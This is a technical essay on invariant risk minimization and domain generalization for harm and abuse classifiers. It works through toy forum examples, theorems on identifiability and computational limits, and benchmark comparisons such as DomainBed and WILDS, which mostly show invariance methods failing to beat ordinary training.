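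Consulting a simulation of every member of a population would take a lot of computation. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) proves that a system can create far fewer simulations than there are people, and consult only a few of them for each question, while still representing the population's views in approximate proportion. Its experiments used two datasets, and it does not settle what to do if the simulations are less accurate for some subgroups than for others. That could be a serious problem for reclaimed slurs, because the models that Dorn and colleagues tested did worst on posts by the people whose views would matter most.

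SAGE is better suited to giving advice than to moderation, because a platform can't both remove a post and leave it up. It has to decide whose judgment prevails. The first step also brings back the problem of choosing environments, since somebody must decide which population suits a question.

### What could still be shared

One reply is that these examples concern offense, and that people may judge physical injury and death much more uniformly. Some labels, such as whether a patient died, hardly depend on opinion. For requests to AI systems, the evidence is indirect. In Li and colleagues' study, prompts about self-harm, crime or harm to children received higher ratings than those about psychological or social harm. People therefore considered tangible dangers worse, but they may not have agreed about them more.

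Li and colleagues found that ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm, which suggests more agreement about the extremes. But they chose borderline prompts, and planned for only about 3% of the set to come from the two most harmful of their eleven levels. One prompt that divided people asked which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. People could all agree that self-harm is bad and still disagree about whether answering would contribute to it.

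Another reply is that norms can be inputs. Zhu and colleagues, who use the term "posterior drift" for concept shift that changes the best classifier, ask how much a system gains by receiving a description $M$ of the environment along with the input $X$. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ be the best rule without the description and $f_{M}$ the best rule with it, and let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{M}$ be their error rates. Then

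$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_M\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{M} \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_M),$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up. So a description helps most when it often changes the verdict and the new verdict is a confident one. For comments containing the slur, knowing the community changes the verdict on the half that come from R. The two labels there have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a difference of 0.6. The lower limit on the gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points, which is exactly the improvement from 55% to 85% in the table. If the best verdict never depends on the environment, the gain is zero. Zhu and colleagues think this is the case for many image benchmarks, because a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same correct label.

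They tested the idea on sentences that annotators had rated from very negative to very positive. Without the annotators' backgrounds, a model predicted 49.1% of ratings correctly with ordinary training and 48.1% with IRM. When the model also received a profile of the annotator, accuracy rose to 90.5%. However, the ratings measured sentiment rather than harm. Each profile had twelve entries, including age, income, region and politics, which may come close to identifying an individual. If the same person appeared in the training data, the model could have learned that person's rating habits instead of a general relation between background and judgment.

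Predicting the ratings of strangers is harder. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues predicted the stars that Amazon reviewers gave to products, and none of the test reviewers had appeared in training. Giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

Li and colleagues provide evidence about harm itself. They showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 23.3 when it saw a written summary of the person's values instead and 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings. So individual standards are at least partly learnable. But this method needs many ratings from each person, and like the community's name in the slur example, it doesn't help with someone who hasn't supplied any.

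A compromise is to look for rules that hold within groups of environments. Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher James Woodward's view that a relationship can be invariant under some changes and not others. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* applies a similar idea to IRM by dividing environments into groups and seeking invariance only within each group. If one group contained communities that had reclaimed the slur and another contained communities that hadn't, a method could keep the slur as a feature in both while still discarding a feature whose meaning varied within a group.

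*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines the requirement that features have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. This condition differs from IRM's. The paper proves that if the best features meet this condition exactly, adding environments can never increase the information those features carry about the label, and may reduce it. Its alternative trains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. Each expert's features have to match only across the environments it is mainly used for.

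On a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this partial matching method was right 90.9% of the time in an unfamiliar style. The same architecture scored 89.1% with no matching, but requiring invariance by matching features across all environments lowered its score to 87.1%. The partial method took about 12 times as long to train as a standard network.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only images, so their results support the general principle rather than its application to harm. Their router also chooses experts based on the input. That can work for a sketch, which looks different from a photograph, but the same sentence containing a slur can appear in both R and O. To choose correctly, the router would also need context, such as the author's group or other posts from the community.

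## Can the stable rule be identified from the data available?

Even if people everywhere apply the same rule for what counts as abuse, a developer has to find that rule using data from a few places, and other rules may fit those data equally well. Lopez-Paz describes IRM as "doubly underspecified" in practice, because developers have only some of the possible environments and a limited number of examples from each.

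Three conditions have to hold in addition to a constant labeling rule:

- The training environments must differ in how every spurious feature, and every combination of spurious features, relates to the label.
- The environments must overlap, meaning that similar inputs turn up in more than one of them.
- No unrecorded cause of the label may change between environments.

Unrecorded causes can make a rule fail in a new environment without any sign of the problem in the training data. In the earlier example, insults between friends aren't abusive. Suppose that 83% of insults between strangers are. If friends write 10% of the insults on forums A and B, then 75% of comments with an insult are abusive on both, as in the original example. If friends write 60% of the insults on forum C, only 33% of comments with an insult are abusive there. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional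 robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyze a model in which hidden factors influence both the inputs and the label, but they still have to assume that those factors behave the same way in every environment.

Overlap matters because a method has to compare the outcomes of similar inputs across environments. If every comment on A contained an insult and no comment on B did, nobody could check whether the two forums judge insults alike. Environments that differ greatly are more informative but overlap less. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated strongly shifted environments and tried several statistical tests that should wrongly reject the true causes only 5% of the time. One published test rejected them in at least 97% of runs, while the test Patel adopted did so in 6% to 9%.

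### Two forums that are too similar

Suppose mentions of the identity group match abuse 90% of the time on both forums, instead of 80% on A and 90% on B. Two opposite accounts then fit the data:

- Insults make comments abusive, with 75% reliability, and people who post abuse tend to mention the group, with 90% reliability.
- Mentions make comments abusive, with 90% reliability, and people who post abuse tend to add insults, with 75% reliability.

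Every combination of insult, mention and label is equally common under both accounts, so no amount of data from these forums can show which account is true. The stable rule uses insults if the first is true and mentions if the second is. IRM doesn't help, because every set of features passes its test. Like ordinary training, it therefore relies on mentions, which are the more accurate signal. If the first account is true, the resulting classifier fails on forum C just as the original did.

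When the figures are 80% and 90%, the second account fails because it would require mentions to make comments abusive more reliably on B than on A, and we have assumed that the labeling rule is the same on both. Only the difference of ten percentage points identifies the insult rule.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) turns this idea into a measure of environment diversity. Take all inputs whose invariant features have the value $x$. For each spurious feature $j$, find its average among those inputs in every environment, and let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The diversity is

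$$D = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\Big]}.$$

In the forum example, the insult is the invariant feature and mention of the group is the only spurious one, so $D$ depends on how often comments mention the group.

| Training forums | Mention rate, comments with an insult | Mention rate, comments without | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both at 90% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 0 |
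| A at 80%, B at 90% | 65%, 70% | 35%, 30% | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | 65%, 70%, 30% | 35%, 30%, 70% | 0.40 |

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which the label influences the spurious features, the paper proves that the invariant features can't be identified when diversity is zero, even with unlimited data. When diversity is above zero, the total number of examples needed is proportional to $1/D^2$, provided the environments vary every spurious direction. This is only a rough guide for the forums, because their features are yes-or-no, but it suggests that adding forum C would reduce the data needed 64-fold. If mentions matched abuse 89% of the time on A and 90% on B, $D$ would be 0.005, and the developer would need about 100 times as much data as for the original pair.

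A developer can't calculate $D$ directly without knowing which features are invariant. The paper suggests checking how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. For insults, the correlation is 0.5 on both A and B, but for mentions it is 0.6 on A and 0.8 on B. If all such differences are small, the paper recommends collecting data from more varied sources before collecting more from the same ones. In its simulations, increasing diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the proportion of invariant features found from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample tenfold raised it from 70% to 100%.

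The evidence from images is harder to interpret. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds hint at the species, IRM's accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 74% to 86% when the environments were more diverse. Ordinary training also improved, from 68% to 84%, probably because the more diverse version had a weaker link between background and species. On Colored MNIST with zero diversity, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, against 54% for ordinary training. Comparing the environments can't have produced that advantage, so IRM's penalty must have helped in some other way.

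### More spurious features than environments

Real text has many spurious features, and a high value of $D$ can come from just one of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs to eliminate them all. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has invariant features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_e$:

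$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner receives only a scrambled version of the features, $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, but has unlimited data and knows which environment each example came from.

If the scrambling is linear, the answer depends on whether there are more environments than spurious dimensions. If there are, then apart from rare coincidences, every useful rule that meets IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. If there are not, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, then some rule that uses spurious features also meets the constraint. That rule has a lower error than the invariant one, so IRM selects it instead.

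This can happen with two forums and two spurious features, one that scores a comment for mentions of the group and one that scores it for capital letters. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 among comments with the same label. On forum A, abusive comments average 1.5 for mentions and 0.5 for capitals. On forum B, they average 0.5 for mentions and 1.5 for capitals. Harmless comments have the negatives of these averages. Neither score is stable across the forums, but their sum is, because it averages 2 for abusive comments and −2 for harmless ones on both. A rule based on the sum is right 92% of the time.

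Suppose the only invariant feature is right 75% of the time. IRM will combine it with the sum of the two spurious scores and be right 94% of the time, and ordinary training on the pooled data will learn the same classifier. On a forum where both spurious scores are reversed, this classifier is right 16% of the time. A third training forum could have prevented the mistake. If abusive comments there averaged 1.5 on each score, the sum would average 3, unlike in the first two forums, and IRM would not use it.

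This threshold improves on the original guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues. For ten inputs, nine of them spurious, their theorem needs 19 environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that 10 are enough and 9 may not be. The main identifiability condition in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* also requires one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, although the paper notes that fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary in a simple enough pattern. Either requirement may be hard to meet for text, because language models represent a comment with thousands of numbers and a collection of harm labels typically comes from a handful of sources.

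Neural networks aren't linear, and for them Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more damaging result. They construct a predictor that seems invariant in training but behaves like an ordinary one elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each training environment and each label, large enough to contain nearly all of the training data.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
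3. Outside them, use every feature, as ordinary training would.

The IRM penalty on this predictor is tiny because so few training examples fall outside the balls, about four in a million with 400 spurious dimensions and moderately sized balls. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, nearly every input falls outside, so the predictor relies on spurious features again. If the relationship between those features and the label is strongly reversed there, the predictor is wrong at least about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of error like the one in V-REx.

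The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out, the proof also depends on environments that hardly overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training would work just as well. The forum example falls between these two cases. All four types of comment appear on both A and B, so no predictor can single out new comments as unlike the training data. But neither forum resembles C, so ordinary training fails on C and IRM does not.

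### A penalty that accepts the wrong rule

A method can miss the right rule even when the environments are enough to identify it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* compares IRM with IRMv1, its practical approximation. In the forum example, suppose predicting abuse from insults is wrong 10% of the time on every forum. Predicting it from mentions is wrong 20% of the time on one training forum, 25% on another and 90% on the test forum. The table shows each method's estimate that a comment is abusive, followed by its loss (half the average squared error, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$). Ignoring both features gives a loss of 0.50.

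| Method | Insult and mention | Insult only | Loss, training forums | Loss, test forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 72% | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 90% | 90% | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strongest penalty | 98% | 65% | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM finds the invariant rule, but IRMv1 relies on mentions even more than ordinary training does. On both training forums, its rule is slightly too confident when the insult and the mention agree and not confident enough when they disagree. IRMv1 checks only the overall scale of the scores, so these errors cancel out and the penalty is zero. Adding more training forums doesn't help as long as mentions are wrong less than 28% of the time on each. Increasing the penalty makes things worse by moving the solution steadily from the ordinary training solution toward the rule in the last row.

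At a threshold of 50%, all three methods flag the same comments, so the harm depends on how a platform uses the scores. If the platform uses IRMv1 and removes only comments that score above 70%, it leaves up every insult without a mention, and 99% of those comments on the test forum are abusive. When the researchers trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these error rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally badly.

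The paper also describes a case where IRM selects a poor rule. Two features, when present, are equally strong evidence in every environment. The first is absent from a third of inputs everywhere, while the second can be absent from almost none or almost all, depending on the environment. The example is built so that no rule using both features is invariant, so IRM has to select one. If the second feature is common in the training environments, IRM selects it because it gives the lower training error. The resulting rule is barely better than guessing in an environment where that feature almost never appears. A classifier could fail in the same way by relying on explicit threats, if they were common on the training forums and rare elsewhere.

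Both versions can fail when data is limited. If the true error rate of insults is 25% on each of three forums, the rates in a sample might be 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, so no rule based on insults is exactly invariant in that sample. Applied strictly, IRMv1's constraint then leaves only a rule that ignores every feature, and according to the paper, full IRM will probably fail in the same way. A weaker penalty allows for this noise, but it can also allow a spurious feature that varies only a little.

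In the paper's most favorable result, two environments are almost always enough for IRM to find every invariant rule. The result assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the environments belong to a family whose probabilities change so smoothly that any small part of the family determines the rest. The forums in the example meet these assumptions because they differ only in how reliable mentions are. Real forums differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows whether they belong to such a family.

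### Causes as the smallest invariant set

Even with ideal environments, some doubt remains about which features are causes. Suppose we also record the day of the week on which each comment appeared, which has nothing to do with abuse. If insults alone pass a test of invariance, insults and the day together will pass it too. Patel proves that, under suitable conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects. So the direct causes are the smallest invariant set, but rarely the only one.

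Besides a constant labeling rule, the theorem requires environments that differ enough to rule out any set that contains an effect of the label and any set that omits a cause. The different mention rates on A and B rule out the sets that contain an effect. But insults are equally common on both, so A and B can't rule out the sets that omit a cause, and invariant causal prediction needed a forum with more insults to return an answer.

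*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* gives an example with two causes, one effect and one irrelevant feature, where the two environments change only the effect. Of the 16 possible sets of features, 8 are invariant, including the empty set. If the environments had met Patel's conditions, only two sets would have been invariant, the causes alone and the causes with the irrelevant feature.

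An extra feature of this kind is nearly harmless for prediction, since it adds no information about the label once the causes are known. The ambiguity matters more if someone claims to have discovered what makes comments abusive. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* removes irrelevant features in a second step and proves that, with enough data, this recovers the smallest set in a linear model. Patel's simulations suggest that this can require a lot of data. With 1,000 features, four of them causes, his method for finding the smallest set never recovered the exact causes at a sample size of 250, and did so in three of eight runs at 2,000.

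The ambiguity is greater for text, where the causes are hidden. Bing and colleagues prove that invariance can't recover hidden causes. If we scramble the true causes with any reversible function and the classifier undoes the scrambling, every prediction stays the same, so we can't tell from the predictions which version is right.

### When the search takes too long

Even if the data identify the rule, finding it may be impractical. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that even deciding whether a useful invariant set exists is NP-hard for linear models with two environments. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

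The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the variables in a long logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It converts this problem into two environments in which each solution corresponds to one invariant set, so a fast way of finding invariant sets would also solve the logic problem quickly. The result assumes that every correlation is known exactly, so more data would not help. It still holds when the environments identify the right set, and when predictions from all the wrong sets vary widely. Finding the most accurate linear predictor, by contrast, takes only routine arithmetic.

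*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* shows a related computational limit on learning from samples. It assumes that no fast algorithm can find a hidden signal that depends on only a few of many variables, then adds one spurious feature whose link to the label differs between environments. Checking every candidate rule finds the invariant one with a manageable amount of data. Under the paper's assumption, no fast algorithm can do the same, because it would also find the hidden signal.

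This second result is weaker evidence against invariance. The paper acknowledges that its assumption doesn't follow from established results. The difficulty also comes from the hidden signal, not the spurious feature, so finding the signal would be just as hard with ordinary training. In the paper's simulations on instances designed to be hard, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as checking every set of features.

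Both results describe worst cases, and particular problems can be much easier. If a few spurious features vary strongly and the rest of the data are stable, as in Colored MNIST, simple comparisons of correlations may be enough. The paper that proves NP-hardness also proposes a compromise method, which penalizes each feature according to how much predictions that use it vary between environments. Users can limit the method's computing time, but they then need stronger assumptions to guarantee the right answer.

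### Guarantees without identification

When the data fit several rules, a developer can still ask how badly a particular classifier might do in a new environment. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate this from the training data and a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ there. They find the largest error the classifier could have under any set of structural causal models that reproduces the data and is consistent with the diagram. They prove that this upper limit is tight, so a lower one would require further data or assumptions.

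In the two forums described earlier, mentions match abuse 90% of the time. If the developer's diagram assumes that insults cause abuse, abuse causes mentions, and only the mechanism for mentions may change, a rule based on mentions could be wrong 100% of the time, since on a new forum mentions might appear in every harmless comment and no abusive one. The insult rule is wrong at most 25% of the time, and no classifier can guarantee a lower error rate, because mentions might become uninformative. If the developer reverses the arrows and lets the mechanism for insults change instead, the maximum error becomes 10% for the mention rule and 100% for the insult rule. The data are the same in both cases, so which rule is safe depends only on the diagram.

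A rule based on an effect of the label can even be safer than one based on the label's causes. In one of Jalaldoust and colleagues' simulations, a rule based on the direct causes was wrong 20% of the time in both training environments and in a new one. Adding an unstable feature reduced the error to 1% and 4% in the training environments but raised it to 49% in the new one, and it could have reached 90% in others. A third rule used a single effect of the label, produced by a stable mechanism, and was wrong between 3% and 5% of the time in all three environments. When the researchers searched for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, they found this third rule.

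On Colored MNIST, they estimated the worst error each trained network could have if the link between color and label changed arbitrarily. It was 95% for ordinary training, 90% for a method that minimizes error in the worst training environment, and 65% for IRM, all worse than guessing. A network trained on gray images had a worst-case error of 25%. Their own method also reached 25%, by repeatedly generating the most damaging environment the diagram allowed and retraining on it. They caution that the comparison isn't fair to the other methods, which had no access to the diagram.

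Kostin and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for linear models that doesn't require a full diagram. They assume limits on how strongly the inputs can affect the target and on how far conditions can shift. The inputs' effects can be learned from the training data only in directions that varied between environments. Among directions that did not vary, the safest model ignores those where large shifts are possible and gives some weight to those where only small shifts are possible. Its worst-case error still grows with the size of the shift, but more slowly than under ordinary training or an existing robust method. In tests on gene activity, existing robust methods fell further behind the best achievable results as more of the test data came from unfamiliar interventions.

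All of these guarantees depend on someone correctly deciding what can change. If our diagram left out friendship, we would calculate a guaranteed error of at most 25% for the insult rule, but the rule would be wrong 46% of the time on a forum where friends write 60% of the insults.

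## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on general benchmarks?

A developer can't be sure that a causal diagram is complete, but can set one environment aside, train on the others and measure how well each method does on the unseen one. In years of such tests, mostly on images, IRM and V-REx have usually done about as well as ordinary training or worse. The clearest exceptions are datasets that researchers built around a spurious feature whose relationship to the label reverses in the test data.

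### DomainBed and WILDS

Early papers on the problem used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their scores were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a single set of tests called DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They ran nine methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all of them.

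PACS, a typical DomainBed dataset, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with each style as the test and average the four accuracies. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) list these averages for four DomainBed datasets in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*.

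| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| V-REx | 84.9% | 78.3% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 69.0% |

The three averages are within half a point of each other, and IRM beats ERM on two datasets and loses on two.

Invariance should help most in the worst environment, and an average could hide an advantage there. Yeom and colleagues also list results from a 2022 paper on five datasets where some classes are rare and the mix of classes differs between environments. On all five, IRM's accuracy in its worst environment was lower than ERM's, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The test is slightly unfair, because changing the mix of classes alters how often a given feature goes with each label, even if the feature itself is reliable.

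*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of distribution shift that arise in real use, with data ranging from toxic comments to wildlife photographs. In the wildlife task, a model has to identify species in pictures from automatic cameras, and it is tested on cameras in new locations. Nguyen and colleagues tested three closely related models on a simplified version of this task. A standard model scored 47 out of 100 at familiar locations and 27 at new ones. Their own method, which requires invariance only within groups of environments, did better in both settings, with scores of 51 and 33, but still scored 18 points lower at new locations than at familiar ones.

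*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes from DomainBed and WILDS that the choice of settings, the coverage of the data and equal effort in tuning can matter as much as the method.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations have found much the same. Vuong, Vo and colleagues noted in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) that methods with a strong theoretical basis, including invariant prediction, had still not consistently beaten ERM in fair comparisons.

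In a June 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, ERM scored 83.8% on PACS and IRM scored 81.1%. IRM trailed by 8 to 11 points on the other three datasets. Its scores there are hard to reconcile with those from Yeom and colleagues, who used the same type of network and the same rule for choosing settings. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, Nguyen and colleagues reported 38.7% for IRM and 47.2% for ERM, while Yeom and colleagues reported 47.6% and 46.1%. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, partly because Nguyen and colleagues took some of their baseline scores from earlier work and reproduced others. But the nine-point difference suggests that IRM is probably very sensitive to how people run it, which is a practical disadvantage.

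In the largest recent study, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained models to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from phone motion-sensor data rather than images. One set of tests used an unseen dataset, and the other used an unseen sensor position, such as the shin instead of the waist. They ran more than 410,000 experiments, varying the network, the initial training and the objective, which was either ERM or one of twelve alternatives.

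With everything else held at its default, none of the twelve methods was significantly better than ERM in aggregate, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. Napoli and Borin didn't test IRM, but they did test V-REx. Over all the settings they tried, it beat ERM in only 34% of runs and was 4.6 points less accurate on average, the largest deficit of the twelve. That average includes poor choices of penalty strength, so it exaggerates the deficit of a well-tuned V-REx. One version of V-REx, combined with a different network design and extra initial training, ranked second among all configurations for new body positions. The top configuration combined the same two additions with an improved version of ERM.

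*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers gave nine methods the same tuning budget (the default settings and ten random alternatives) and trained 7,402 networks. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is accurate for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but less accurate for detecting motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. A network trained directly on the test environment scored 99.9% on the motor task, so every method scored far below what was achievable.

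The benchmark includes JAT but not IRM or V-REx. JAT trains a network to produce features that a second network can't use to identify the environment. Its average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of dataset and input. This is some of the better recent evidence for enforcing invariance. However, MOOSA beat JAT in nine of the ten without any invariance penalty. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reassembling scrambled inputs and predicting one kind of input from another.

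### Methods that do beat ordinary training

Some methods have beaten ERM by a few points on these benchmarks, and several of them are not designed to learn invariance. The gains below are in percentage points of average accuracy in unseen environments.

| Method | What it changes | Compares environments? | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | Averages the network's weights from many moments in training | No | 3.1 (Yeom) |
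| SAGM | Seeks weights that still work well after small changes | No | 2.5 (Yeom), 2.1 (Nguyen) |
| ERM++ with DDG | Improves the training procedure and adapts the network's filters to each input | No | 2.9 on new datasets (Napoli and Borin) |
| Fishr | Makes training signals vary by similar amounts in each environment | Yes | 1.0 (Nguyen) |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of features across environments | Yes | 1.4 (Yeom), −1.7 (Nguyen) |
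| RC-Align | Brings together features of same-label examples from different environments | Yes | 4.1 (Yeom) |

Changing the network can help as much as changing the method. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the usual image network with a newer design of similar size, ERM's average rose from 59.8% to 61.9%, matching SAGM's score on the older network. The effect varied by dataset, with ERM gaining more than five points on OfficeHome and losing more than five on TerraIncognita.

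Yeom and colleagues' RC-Align has the largest gain in the table and uses a form of invariance. On the VLCS dataset, its alignment penalty alone raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. Adding artificial blends of training examples and a training procedure that simulates unseen environments raised it to 81.0%. But like the matching that Nguyen and colleagues studied, RC-Align compares features among images with the same label, so its invariance condition differs from IRM's. Researchers also tend to get the best results from their own methods, so others need to confirm the gain.

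Vuong and colleagues suggest why averaging weights has worked better than penalizing differences. A model that works in every environment must be as accurate as possible in each training environment, and its features must preserve all the information about the stable causes of the label. Invariance methods aim at further conditions that would guarantee that a model works everywhere, but nobody can check those with only a few training environments. A method that pursues them may violate one of the two necessary conditions.

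For example, suppose sarcastic insults are equally abusive on two forums but more common on one. A method that makes the features look alike across them may discard sarcasm, even though it is part of the stable rule. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles, which combine several models or average one model's weights over time, help preserve such information.

### How to choose the penalty strength

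Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as the penalty strength, and DomainBed compares three rules. The developer can choose the settings with the best accuracy on fresh examples from the training environments, on training environments left out one at a time, or on the test environment itself. The third rule is cheating in most real situations, but it shows how much better the choice could have been.

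The original forum example shows why the honest rules can fail. A classifier trained on forums A and B relies on mentions of the identity group if the penalty is weak, and learns the insult rule if the penalty is strong.

| Data used for choosing | Mention rule | Insult rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comments from A and B | 85% | 75% | Mention rule |
| Each of A and B, left out in turn | 85% | 75% | Mention rule |
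| Comments from C, the test forum | 10% | 75% | Insult rule |

Either rule that uses only the forums the developer can see turns the penalty off, because the spurious feature is more accurate on those forums. Leaving out a forum also gives IRM only one forum to train on, with nothing to compare it to.

A developer who picks a strong penalty without considering accuracy can do much worse. Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty that makes features similar across environments on PACS.

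| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in an unseen style | 89.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 16.1% |

At the best strength, the penalty added 2.5 points. At the highest strength, a separate classifier could barely tell from the features which of the three training styles an image came from. The penalty had removed almost all the style information, as intended, but also nearly all the information that distinguishes one kind of object from another, such as a dog from a guitar. There is also no standard strength to use. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), for example, searched for IRM and V-REx settings separately in each experiment.

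Choosing when to stop training raises the same difficulty. Napoli and Borin saved each network at regular intervals, then compared the version that did best in the training environments with the version that did best in the test environment. For the strongest configurations that changed the network, the initial training and the objective together, selecting by training environments gave an average gain over ERM of 2.3 points on new datasets, while selecting by the test environment gave 4.3. For new body positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Training had produced better models, but the available data did not show which ones they were.

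These benchmarks test the selection rule as much as the method. But a platform that has never seen forum C also has to use a selection rule, so failures caused by that rule would happen in practice too.

A small labeled sample from an unusual environment would help a great deal in choosing settings. The wildlife part of WILDS includes labeled pictures from extra cameras that researchers use only for this purpose. A platform with 20,000 training comments could label 200 from forum C, which would be enough to easily distinguish 10% accuracy from 75%. Adding those 200 comments to the training data wouldn't fix ordinary training, which in this example needs about 13% of its comments to come from C, so an invariance penalty could be worth having here.

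### When a benchmark can show the benefit

Defenders of invariance also argue that many benchmarks can't measure its benefits, because their spurious features remain predictive in the test environment. A model that ignores these features therefore scores lower.

The forums make this precise. Suppose a classifier follows the mention rule on a random fraction $w$ of comments and the insult rule on the rest. Its accuracy on the training forums is $75 + 10w$ percent. On a new forum where mentions match abuse $m$ percent of the time, its accuracy is $75 + (m-75)w$. Eliminating $w$ gives

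$$\text{accuracy on the new forum} = 75 + \frac{m-75}{10}\,\big(\text{accuracy in training} - 75\big).$$

If $m$ is 80, the slope is 0.5, so classifiers that do better in training also do better on the new forum, and ordinary training gives the better results. On forum C, where $m$ is 10, the slope is −6.5, so each point of training accuracy gained by using mentions lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. A benchmark can therefore show the value of ignoring a spurious feature only if the feature becomes less reliable than the stable rule. If accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar environments rises together across many models, the benchmark probably doesn't meet this condition. The three wildlife models are a small example, since the best one at familiar locations was also the best at new ones.

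Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*. They tested the same methods on artificial datasets with a controlled spurious feature, such as an object's color, and on more realistic images. The first column of numbers shows the difference between ERM's accuracy in its best and worst test environments, and the other columns show average accuracies.

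| Dataset | ERM, best minus worst | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored objects | 86 points | 41.1% | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| Objects paired with digits | 86 points | 40.4% | 61.5% | 62.3% |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 11 points | 72.4% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| VLCS | 12 points | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| PACS | 14 points | 70.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

IRM and V-REx beat ERM by more than 20 points on the artificial datasets, where ERM's accuracy collapses in some environments, but they barely improve on it on the other datasets, where there is no such collapse. This supports the defense of invariance methods, since PACS and VLCS evidently don't contain the kind of shift these methods address. CelebA is slightly harder to explain this way, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the link between smiling and hair color, and IRM still gained only 0.1 points. However, ERM's accuracy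 varied little between environments, so the network probably hadn't relied much on hair color.

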